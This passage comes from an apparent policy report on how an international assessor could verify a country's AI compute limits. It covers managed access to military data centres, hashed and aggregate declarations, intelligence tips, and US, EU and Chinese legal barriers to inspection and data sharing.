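The trade-off also makes a refusal hard to interpret. According to research cited by Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. An assessor that treated every refusal as an admission would sometimes be wrong.

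*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that secrecy and doubt can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts inspectors, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

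### Why the national file is more sensitive than the site files

Each of Country A's twelve site files lists the site's chips, operator and power supply. A rival who stole one file would learn about only one site, but a rival with all twelve might notice that seven sites depend on the same gas pipeline, or work out how quickly the government could gather 300,000 H100e for a military project.

The rival could also estimate the government's share by subtraction. If Country A declares a total of 1,000,000 H100e and its firms' public reports add up to 930,000, the other 70,000 may well belong to the government, even though that number appears in none of the site files.

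Reports reveal even more as they accumulate. Daley points out that a series of aggregate figures could show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. If a developer used 20% of its chips in most months and then 95% for three months, a competitor could guess that a new model was coming. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI might infer from the same data in ten years.

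This is a problem for whole-state assessment, which depends on combining sources. An assessor could limit the risk by dividing the information between teams. For example, one team could add up each developer's computing across all sites without seeing addresses, while another compared addresses with satellite images without seeing developers' names. However, neither team would notice an anomaly that shows up only when the two sets of information are combined.

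Daley wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers this unproven for frontier computing against a hostile government.

### A military data centre that stays closed

Suppose Country A declares a military data centre but will not open it. Analysts estimate from the cooling equipment that it has 80 megawatts of IT power, or about 94,000 H100e. Given Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the true figure is probably between about 67,000 and 132,000, so analysts cannot tell from the estimate whether the site is large enough to break Country A's limit of 100,000.

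The assessor could exclude the site and judge only civilian AI. This is the easiest option to negotiate, but Country A could then move a forbidden project there, or exempt another data centre by calling it military. An agreement that allowed exclusions would at least need to limit their number and size.

A second option is to count the chips without asking how they are used. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a similar proposal to track how much computing each country's military AI uses. Inspectors might not have to enter a new site, because they could count chips at the gate from the day it opened. An existing site would need one count indoors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years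 and watched every truck that left the gate.

If the assessor counts 60,000 H100e at the site, no training run there can exceed the limit unless Country A links the site to another. If the count is 150,000, the assessor knows only that the army could break the limit.

The third option is managed access, which lets inspectors check the agreed point without seeing unrelated secrets. Soldiers could cover screens and labels and keep the inspectors to a fixed route, while the inspectors chose which racks to open. If Country A had lied about the contents of one rack in ten, opening 30 at random would expose at least one false description about 96% of the time, and the other racks could stay closed. The inspectors would also need records to check what the chips had been used for.

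| Treatment of the military site | Conclusion the assessor could draw about Country A's declared sites |
|---|---|
| Excluded | No violation found in civilian AI; no finding on military AI |
| Chips counted, total below the limit | No violation found in civilian AI; the military site cannot break the limit on its own |
| Chips counted, total above the limit | No violation found in civilian AI; the military site could be breaking the limit |
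| Managed access to chips and records | No violation found at any declared site, for the period the records cover |

Some forms of access are easier to accept than others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates remote video inspection as relatively established, and invasive mainly while inspectors set it up. An army might still prefer a temporary visit by inspectors to a permanent camera.

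If the chips' location is itself secret, Harack and colleagues suggest putting them in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility and fit it with sensors that detect tampering. The army could then take it anywhere, as long as the container kept sending monitoring data through a network that hid its position. A rival might still find the container by setting off a small earthquake or electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reaction. Broken chips would also have to wait for repair or go back to the facility. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. More simply, they advise keeping AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that a later inspection exposes less.

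### Ways to disclose less

A country could give its full declaration to the assessor in confidence, but it would then have to trust the assessor not to leak it. It could reduce that risk by keeping its list of data centres and handing over only a cryptographic hash of each entry. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the string. If an inspector later asked about a particular building, the country would reveal that entry, and the matching hash would prove that it had been on the list from the start. The country would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, or a rival could hash every likely address and look for matches. The method cannot reveal an omission until someone finds the missing building.

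Aggregate reporting gives only totals, such as the number of chips in the country or the share of computing used for training. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya (2026) argues that totals alone are not enough between rivals. He describes a hypothetical agreement that allows only approved models and bans certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. He considers running an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to catch. A data centre that did this would report the same amount of computing as one that ran the model for office work.

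Cankaya's objection is strongest for rules about what models are and do. Country A's limit concerns only the size of a training run, so a truthful figure for each run would show whether the country had complied. But the assessor would still need the underlying records to check that figure. Aggregate reports can therefore give a rival too little proof of compliance while still revealing the pace and timing of a laboratory's work.

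Measuring what enters and leaves a site is a compromise between seeing only totals and having full access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, where inspectors can monitor the whole cluster at one point instead of chip by chip. Harack and colleagues warn that the owner could still hide messages in data that looks like noise. Inspectors would also have to check that the building had no other connection.

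Cankaya's own design collects more evidence but releases very little of it:

1. Devices attached to the data centre's network copy its traffic and calculate hashes.
2. The assessor receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the records.
3. The assessor later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching records.
4. In a sealed room with no outside connection, computers supplied by both sides rerun the work and compare the results.
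5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

Random checks are enough because a country that wants to cheat secretly must avoid being caught even once. If one job in 10,000 broke the rules, an assessor that checked 30,000 jobs at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that did. A computer error can also produce a mismatch, so a failed check would not prove cheating, and the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate one. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system is still a draft that nobody has tested in a laboratory, and it relies on guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

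Harack and colleagues would send the records to a jointly verified data centre, preferably in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect its hardware and the code it ran. The side that owned the records would supply them, the other side would supply its secret tests, and both would see only the result. If the result was unclear, human experts could look at the data. Because their memories can't be wiped like a computer's, the experts might have to accept a ban on working for AI firms or, in the extreme case, live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

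| Method | State of development in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential declarations | The techniques exist, but no international body collects such declarations for AI | Omissions stay hidden until someone finds the site |
| Aggregate reporting | Possible now | Totals do not show what models did, and are hard to check |
| Measurements at the edge of a site | Research designs | They work only at known sites, and owners may find hidden channels |
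| Jointly verified data centre | Not built | Security problems with no publicly known robust solution |

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about security. It concludes that developers can already use proven technology to build highly secure data centres for running models, if they accept fixed software and limited connections. A joint site would be harder to secure, because each rival would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

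Ordinary inspections are much closer to use than cryptographic methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as deployable now, although it cites earlier work that says the most demanding kind of audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. For the next few years, an assessor would probably have to combine chip counts with managed access, even though both reveal more than cryptographic methods are meant to.

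### Tips from governments with an interest

All these methods protect information about sites the assessor already knows about. To learn about undeclared sites, the assessor would depend heavily on foreign intelligence agencies, as the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues doubt that countries would let an international agency do its own spying, because that would expose them to new risks. They add that other governments find it hard to verify what an intelligence agency reports.

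In one example from February 2026, a senior American official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the government knew. The allegation helped one side of an argument in Washington at the time over which chips to sell to China.

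In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek's plans for a data centre it was building there. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek has a large project in the region, which satellite images could test. But the report concerns Huawei chips and a site under construction, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about Blackwells. To check that claim, someone would have to read the serial numbers of the chips inside or trace the chips from Nvidia's customers, because an image of the roof would not show which chips are there.

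The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If it did, finding no such signs would fit the allegation as well as finding them would. An assessor should ask for a detail that could turn out to be false, such as an address, a delivery date or a number of servers.

The assessor can then test that detail without knowing where it came from. It could look for the delivery in customs data, compare the building's power supply with the claimed number of chips, and ask Country A about the building without mentioning the tip. The final judgement should rest on evidence that the assessor gathered itself, as the IAEA's did in Iran. The assessor could also record how often each government's tips proved accurate. If it visited some randomly chosen sites as well, Country A would find it harder to work out which visits followed a tip, and so who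 had informed on it.

Even if an assessor tests every tip, a lack of tips can mislead, because hidden sites are more likely to be reported in some countries than in others. Suppose Country A and Country B each have a 10% chance of having a hidden data centre. Country A's rivals would find and report such a site 80% of the time, but Country B has powerful friends, and a hidden site there would lead to a tip only 20% of the time. Assuming there are no false tips, if none arrive, the chance of a hidden site falls to about 2% in Country A but only to about 8% in Country B. Before treating a lack of tips as reassuring, an assessor has to ask who was watching and whether they would have reported what they saw.

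Allies can also prevent an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, report that governments tend not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help at monitored sites, but undeclared sites send no computing data, so the trigger there would have to be something like a gap in the chip balance or an unexplained electricity load.

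A jointly verified data centre might eventually let governments compare secrets without exchanging them. Harack and colleagues suggest that a country could enter confidential data about its electricity grid, and a rival could enter its own intelligence on that grid. The computer would report only whether the two sets of data conflicted. But the rival could enter invented power loads to learn about the real grid, and the country could learn from the results how much the rival's spies knew.

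## Legal barriers in the United States, the European Union and China

Even when a government is willing to share information, an assessor can lawfully obtain it only if a public authority has the legal power to get it from the firm that holds it and to pass it to a foreign or international body. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China can each compel firms to reveal part of what an assessor would need, but their AI laws do not provide for an international assessor.

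### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The US Supreme Court sided with the owner and struck down the part of the safety law that allowed warrantless inspections.

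The ruling slows inspections but does not prevent them. The Court expected most businesses to consent. If an owner refuses, inspectors can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a violation. They need only show that they chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how an industry's workers are spread across an area and how often inspectors should visit. A judge can issue the warrant without notifying the owner, so inspectors can still return unannounced.

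Declared data centres would fit such a plan easily, because officials could list them all and choose which to search at random. Undeclared ones are harder to include because officials would not know where they are. A plan might cover every building with a steady electricity load above 50 megawatts, whatever its owner says is inside. But that would include smelters and paper mills, and a judge might doubt that searching them for AI chips was reasonable.

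Much of the evidence in a whole-state assessment can be gathered without entering a facility. The Court noted in *Barlow's* that an inspector may look at anything the public can see, and that employees are free to report what they observe at work. Satellite images and whistleblowers' reports therefore need no warrant. The rule for business records is also looser than the rule for entry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers, the Court required only that the owner be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. An American agency with the right statute could probably get order books and training logs more easily than it could enter a building.

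Inspectors need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that the government will watch them. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court had recognised only four such industries in the 45 years before *Patel*: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. In *Patel*, the Court refused to add hotels.

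Congress might be able to make frontier AI the fifth industry open to inspection without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld such inspections of mines and quarries, although quarries had no long tradition of government regulation. The Court based its decision on how pervasive and regular the regulation was. In *Patel*, the Court observed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a government would argue that frontier AI does. However, federal regulation of AI is currently far from pervasive, and most data centres do ordinary computing. A law that depended on this exception could fail in court when inspectors needed it, so its drafters would be wise to provide for warrants.

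Licensing may not avoid the problem in the United States. Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. A firm could object that this condition makes it give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Hartz, revived a claim of this kind against a Kansas law on licensing kennels. The court held that the lower court had dismissed the claim too early, but did not decide whether the claim was right.

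### Trade secrets and two inspection treaties

American officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Congress can authorize disclosure, but the Constitution may then require the government to compensate the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of test data it had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that breaking a government promise of confidentiality could amount to taking the company's property. The company had no such claim over data it submitted after the law gave notice that the agency might disclose them. An AI reporting law should therefore state from the start that an international assessor will receive the reports. If Congress added this later, firms could have a claim over everything they had already submitted.

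Congress has already solved similar problems for chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private factories, and a 1998 law sets out how they may do so in the United States. The government first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner of a declared plant refuses, officials apply for an administrative warrant. For challenge inspections, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant if the owner refuses. A judge can issue one only on probable cause.

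The 1998 law also shields confidential business information from public-records requests and lets firms sue the US government if an international inspector leaks their secrets. But it weakens the inspections by barring samples from leaving the country for analysis and by letting the President refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. If every country kept this right of refusal, governments could never rely on a challenge inspection to settle a serious suspicion.

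The higher standard for challenge inspections would be a particular problem for an assessor of AI, because it would have to use them for undeclared sites. Courts have never fixed a percentage for probable cause, but a judge would be much more likely to find it on the 66% alarm in Country A than on the 15% alarm in Country B.

The Additional Protocol between the United States and the IAEA, in force since 2009, has an even broader exception. The United States can exclude any activity "with direct national security significance", and the associated places and information, and the IAEA cannot overrule the decision. The United States may also insist on managed access. The exclusion has little effect on the IAEA's work, because the agency does not judge the United States as a whole. In an AI agreement, the same clause could cover any commercial data centre that does classified work, and the assessor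 could then reach no conclusion about those sites.

### The federal reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

For a short time, American AI firms had to report much of what an assessor would want to know. An order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. About 26,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days at half their rated speed. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

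The order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. If Country A's twelve declared data centres were all the same size, each would hold about 83,000 H100e, and their owners would not have had to report any of them. The order was better suited to finding large training runs than to counting a country's chips.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn these duties into a permanent rule with quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The order had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about industries that matter for national defence. A later President could issue a similar order without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force. But the Act protects information that the President considers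 confidential, and it was not written for sharing it with other countries.

State laws now fill part of the gap. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Without these summaries, outsiders might not know that a model exists. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office.

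Neither law requires a list of chips or data centres. California may pass incident reports to its own agencies and the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign or international bodies. A formal agreement between California and such a body might also need the consent of Congress, because the Constitution restricts agreements between US states and foreign powers. Congress could override both laws.

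### Voluntary tests and a sudden export ban

The federal government has since moved from reports on training to tests of finished models. An order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, they also had to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

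The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes how voluntary this is. The think tank, a critic of the administration, points out that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar everyone except US nationals from two new Anthropic models. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban also covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, and the department lifted the restrictions within three weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

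The timing supports the view that firms now have a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order calls the framework. This gives the government leverage, but not a legal right to information. The legal basis for the ban is also open to challenge. Lawfare describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review considers the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

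The framework as it stands would be of little use to an assessor. Its tests can show what a model can do in a cyberattack, but not how many chips there are or where data centres are located. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government may share the results with others.

Export controls could also hinder inspections. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. An international inspector might therefore need a Commerce Department licence to examine a restricted chip design in California. An agreement could solve this with a standing licence for inspectors, but the licence would have to be written before the first visit.

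### Finding American data centres through their electricity use

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has the legal power to require data from major energy consumers. In January 2024, it tried to use that power to conduct a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites use electricity much as data centres do. The agency used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment. Miners sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and EIA halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. In the settlement, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

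EIA's main weakness in the lawsuit was its use of the emergency procedure, and the case did not establish that miners could keep their electricity use secret. The agency has moved more slowly with data centres. It ran voluntary pilot surveys in 2026 and told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it planned to follow them with a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed a yearly survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses and wants to begin in 2027, though the notice does not state whether firms will have to answer. Public comments close on 26 January.

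A threshold of 1 megawatt would capture sites as small as about 1,000 H100e, a hundredth of Country A's limit. The survey could therefore produce the best existing list of American data centres, but an assessor would probably not be allowed to see it, because EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 law that restricts them to statistical use and makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's answers without its consent. Firms are more willing to respond honestly when they are promised secrecy, so if Congress later opened the answers to inspectors, it could damage both the firms' trust and the quality of the survey.

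Utilities may be a more useful source. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 according to The White House, contains measures on data centres' electricity. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the Senate's version would require utilities to report the power they sell to data centres separately from other sales. Suppose a utility reported average sales of 500 megawatts to data centres, while the declared sites in its area used 420. An assessor could find the 80-megawatt gap without seeing any individual customer's bill, and then investigate it.

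Besides sites that generate their own power, the comparison could miss computing hidden inside another business. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) notes that the bill's definition of a data centre excluded equipment that is ancillary to a site with another main purpose. A firm that put chips in a working aluminium smelter could try to use that exclusion.

For the sake of the grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A bill in Congress would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental impact every year, with public access to everything except confidential commercial information. Firms that fail to report would face penalties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán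 Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A survey in Texas offers some evidence of what firms will disclose and to whom. On the governor's instructions, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data centre developers more than 250 questions and promised to keep individual answers confidential. About 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and by 3 December only six were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks the requirement to publish exact coordinates deterred many of them, and it now asks only for the county. Confidential disclosure to an assessor would ask less of firms than publication,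 but many would probably still see a foreign inspector as a bigger risk than their own grid operator.

### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI models than any American agency. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or after the developer learns that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the 2023 American threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the computing and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission on request.

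The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand further information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties depend on where a developer offers its model, not where it trained it. If an American firm trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Germany, it must notify the Commission. If a French firm trains an equally large model for its own research and never offers it to anyone, the Act may not apply. The Commission's records therefore list powerful models on the European market, but are a poor guide to how much AI development takes place in Europe. The Act also exempts models and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

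Of the three jurisdictions' AI rules, only the EU's explicitly allow confidential information to be shared abroad. The Commission and EU countries may exchange it with foreign regulators whose countries have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. An international assessor does not clearly count as a foreign regulator, so the EU would probably have to amend the AI Act or conclude a separate agreement. Either step would extend an existing exception rather than create the first one.

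The EU covers data centres through energy law, which requires owners of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures every year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The figures go into a European database, from which the Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

The EU database covers sites as small as about 500 H100e, far below the size at which satellite images are useful. But the Commission's first technical review of the scheme, in 2025, put the reporting rate at only about a third. If 1,500 sites should report and 1,000 do not, an assessor learns almost nothing from finding a building missing from the database, because its owner probably ignored the rule. The EU could improve reporting without any new power by enforcing the existing requirement.

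European law also gives authorities some information about chips, but not a count of the AI chips in Europe. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Dutch government knows where new chip factories could be. Under the EU's 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can require chip companies to report on their production, but only during an officially declared supply crisis.

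European inspectors face a lower legal barrier to entering business premises than American ones. Human rights law protects these premises, but the European Commission's competition investigators can enter them on the Commission's own decision, provided that a court can review it afterwards. The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable power to search data centres, though EU lawmakers could add one.

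### China

China's AI rules give the government extensive access to information about public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can also require them to explain the source and scale of their training data and how their algorithms work. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering a service to the public, which is also the main gap in the European notifications.

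Chinese firms must also cooperate when security agencies request data for national security purposes. Under the Energy Conservation Law, organisations that use the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year must report their energy use. Converted by heat content, this is a steady electricity load of about 9 megawatts, close to the 10 megawatts that 10,000 H100e would draw. The government could therefore probably compile a good list of the country's large data centres, but foreign assessors would have trouble obtaining it.

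The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without the government's permission. The law is unclear on whether an international AI assessor would count as such a body. A cautious company would ask the government first, because the penalties for a violation include large fines and the suspension of its business. Companies also need a security review before sending abroad any data that the authorities class as "important".

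China's state secrets law is a more serious obstacle because officials can decide what it covers. Secrets can include scientific, technological and economic information as well as military plans, and revised rules that took effect in May 2024 broadened the law's scope. Disputes about whether something is secret go to the secrecy authorities, not to an independent court. A person who passes state secrets to a foreign organisation can face life imprisonment. An engineer could not safely assume that the address of an unlisted data centre falls outside the law.

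China also restricts the transfer of some AI technology. Companies need a licence to export the restricted technologies in its export-control catalogue, which has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020. In October 2026 the government proposed further controls on AI. Such controls would probably not cover chips' serial numbers and locations, but they might cover detailed documentation of how a cluster works. Inspectors could then face the same licensing problem as in the United States.

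These barriers are high for a foreign assessor acting without the government's consent, but much lower if the Chinese leadership agrees to the assessment. The Data Security Law allows the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, and international inspectors already visit Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No Chinese court could strike down an inspection law as the US Supreme Court did in *Barlow's*. But because China lacks independent courts, an assessor would have no recourse if the government withdrew its consent.

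### What legislation can change

Most of the missing information is unavailable because legislatures have not required anyone to report it. Congress could make owners report their AI chips, restore the duty to report large training runs, and authorise an agency to share the results with an assessor. The EU could extend its reporting rules to models that developers never sell. China could do the same by law or regulation. None of these changes would need a treaty, but each of the three would be reluctant to expose its own firms unless the others promised to do the same.

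A treaty could supply that promise and give foreign inspectors a right to enter that would continue after a change of government. In the United States, a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, or Congress could approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities. Neither could override the Constitution, so inspectors would still need consent or a warrant outside the closely regulated industries, and the government might have to compensate firms for lost trade secrets. These limits affect how inspections are carried out and what they cost, but Congress can work within them, as it did in the chemical weapons law.

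The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member country and let a country withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU could therefore open commercial data centres to an assessor, but only France could agree to open the French army's.

Baker recommends creating a limited monitoring system early, with legal powers that governments can expand when they want stronger checks. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The American energy surveys support his advice to start early, since EIA's attempt to move quickly in 2024 failed and its slower replacement will not collect data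 until 2027. But a new President was able to remove the powers in the 2023 order on his first day, which is a reason to put monitoring powers in a statute.

The table shows the legal position for the main facts an assessor would need.

| Fact | United States | European Union | China | What sharing it with an assessor would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and power use of data centres | Some state surveys; national survey proposed for 2027 | Yearly reports from sites of 500 kW or more, with many missing | Large energy users report to the authorities | Changes to secrecy rules in the US and EU; government approval in China |
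| Number of AI chips and their owners | No general duty to report; export licences cover some chips sent abroad | No general duty to report | No known duty for owners to report all their AI chips | New reporting laws, with sharing written in from the start |
| Large training runs | No federal duty since January 2025; state laws cover safety, not every run | Notification above 10²⁵ operations for models on the EU market | Filings for public services, not for internal models | Wider reporting laws; the EU can already share with some foreign regulators |
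| What models can do | Voluntary federal tests; safety reports under state law | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Regulators can assess public services and demand explanations | Publication of the US framework's terms; an EU agreement; Chinese approval |
| What is inside a suspected site | Consent or a warrant, under a law that authorises inspections | No search power for data centres in the AI Act; national laws vary | Security agencies have broad powers | A treaty or invitation, and in the US still consent or a warrant |
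| Military computing | The government knows, but classifies much of it | Each member country decides | Likely to be a state secret | The consent of each government, probably with managed access |

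## Who could make the assessment, and whether national regulators can be relied on

An assessor of Country A needs lawful access to information and reports that other governments, and preferably Country A's own, will believe. Five kinds of assessor could make the assessment. The ratings below are rough.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Credibility to the accused country | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
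| One country's intelligence services | Whatever they can collect secretly | Low, since they serve one government | Low | Days to months for a site they already watch |
| Two rivals checking each other | What their agreement grants, plus their own intelligence | Neither is neutral | High for a clean result, low for an accusation | Fast at agreed sites |
| International inspectorate | What the treaty grants, plus tips | Fairly high, if no government controls its staff and budget | Probably the highest | Months to years |
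| International auditor of national regulators | Laws, records and officials | Fairly high | Fairly high, since the country takes part | Often years between audits |
| Independent researchers | Public information | High, unless a government or AI firm funds them | Depends on whether others can check the evidence | Weeks for a visible site |

### Spies, rivals, inspectors and researchers

Intelligence services could start looking for the thirteenth data centre at once, because they do not need Country A's permission. Harack and colleagues expect intelligence gathering to reveal the broad outline of a country's AI work, such as its investment in chips and power, but not to show reliably what the chips compute. Country A could also dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies, who would rarely be able to show how they knew.

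Countries A and B could instead inspect each other. Country B would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, so if it found nothing, most other governments would be reassured, unless they suspected the two of ignoring each other's violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-country arms control treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Their database also contains ten promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in two-country treaties. A ban on concealment would be useful for AI because hiding cooling equipment under a false roof would then violate the agreement, whatever the chips below were used for.

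Engineers are already testing tools for such mutual checks. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in the field's success. Its pilot system, still in development, reruns work done on a rack of Nvidia chips to check what the rack computed. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects test claims about known chips, so they would not reveal an undeclared cluster.

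Having countries inspect each other becomes unmanageable when a treaty has many members, since 50 countries would make 1,225 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties. These figures reflect what negotiators chose and don't measure which inspectors caught more violations.

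An inspectorate for AI would also have trouble hiring. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Ordinary technicians could count chips, but the inspectorate would also need people who could tell from a training log that something was wrong.

Independent researchers can publish quickly, and anyone can check their public sources, as with Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres. But they have no right to enter buildings or demand answers, and some of their work measures rules instead of activity. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries' oversight of AI agents into tiers from S down to D. A country reaches the top tier if it has rules, oversight and traceability and its regulators have taken action, so a secret government project would not change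 its tier.

### How aviation auditors grade a government

The remaining kind of assessor relies on national regulators. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification, because the assessor judges AI activity through an intermediary instead of examining it directly. They expect governments that want to check others to prefer direct verification, because it gives more reliable information, and governments being checked to prefer indirect verification, because it keeps foreigners away from their most valuable secrets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats audits of regulators as more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than IAEA-style inspections.

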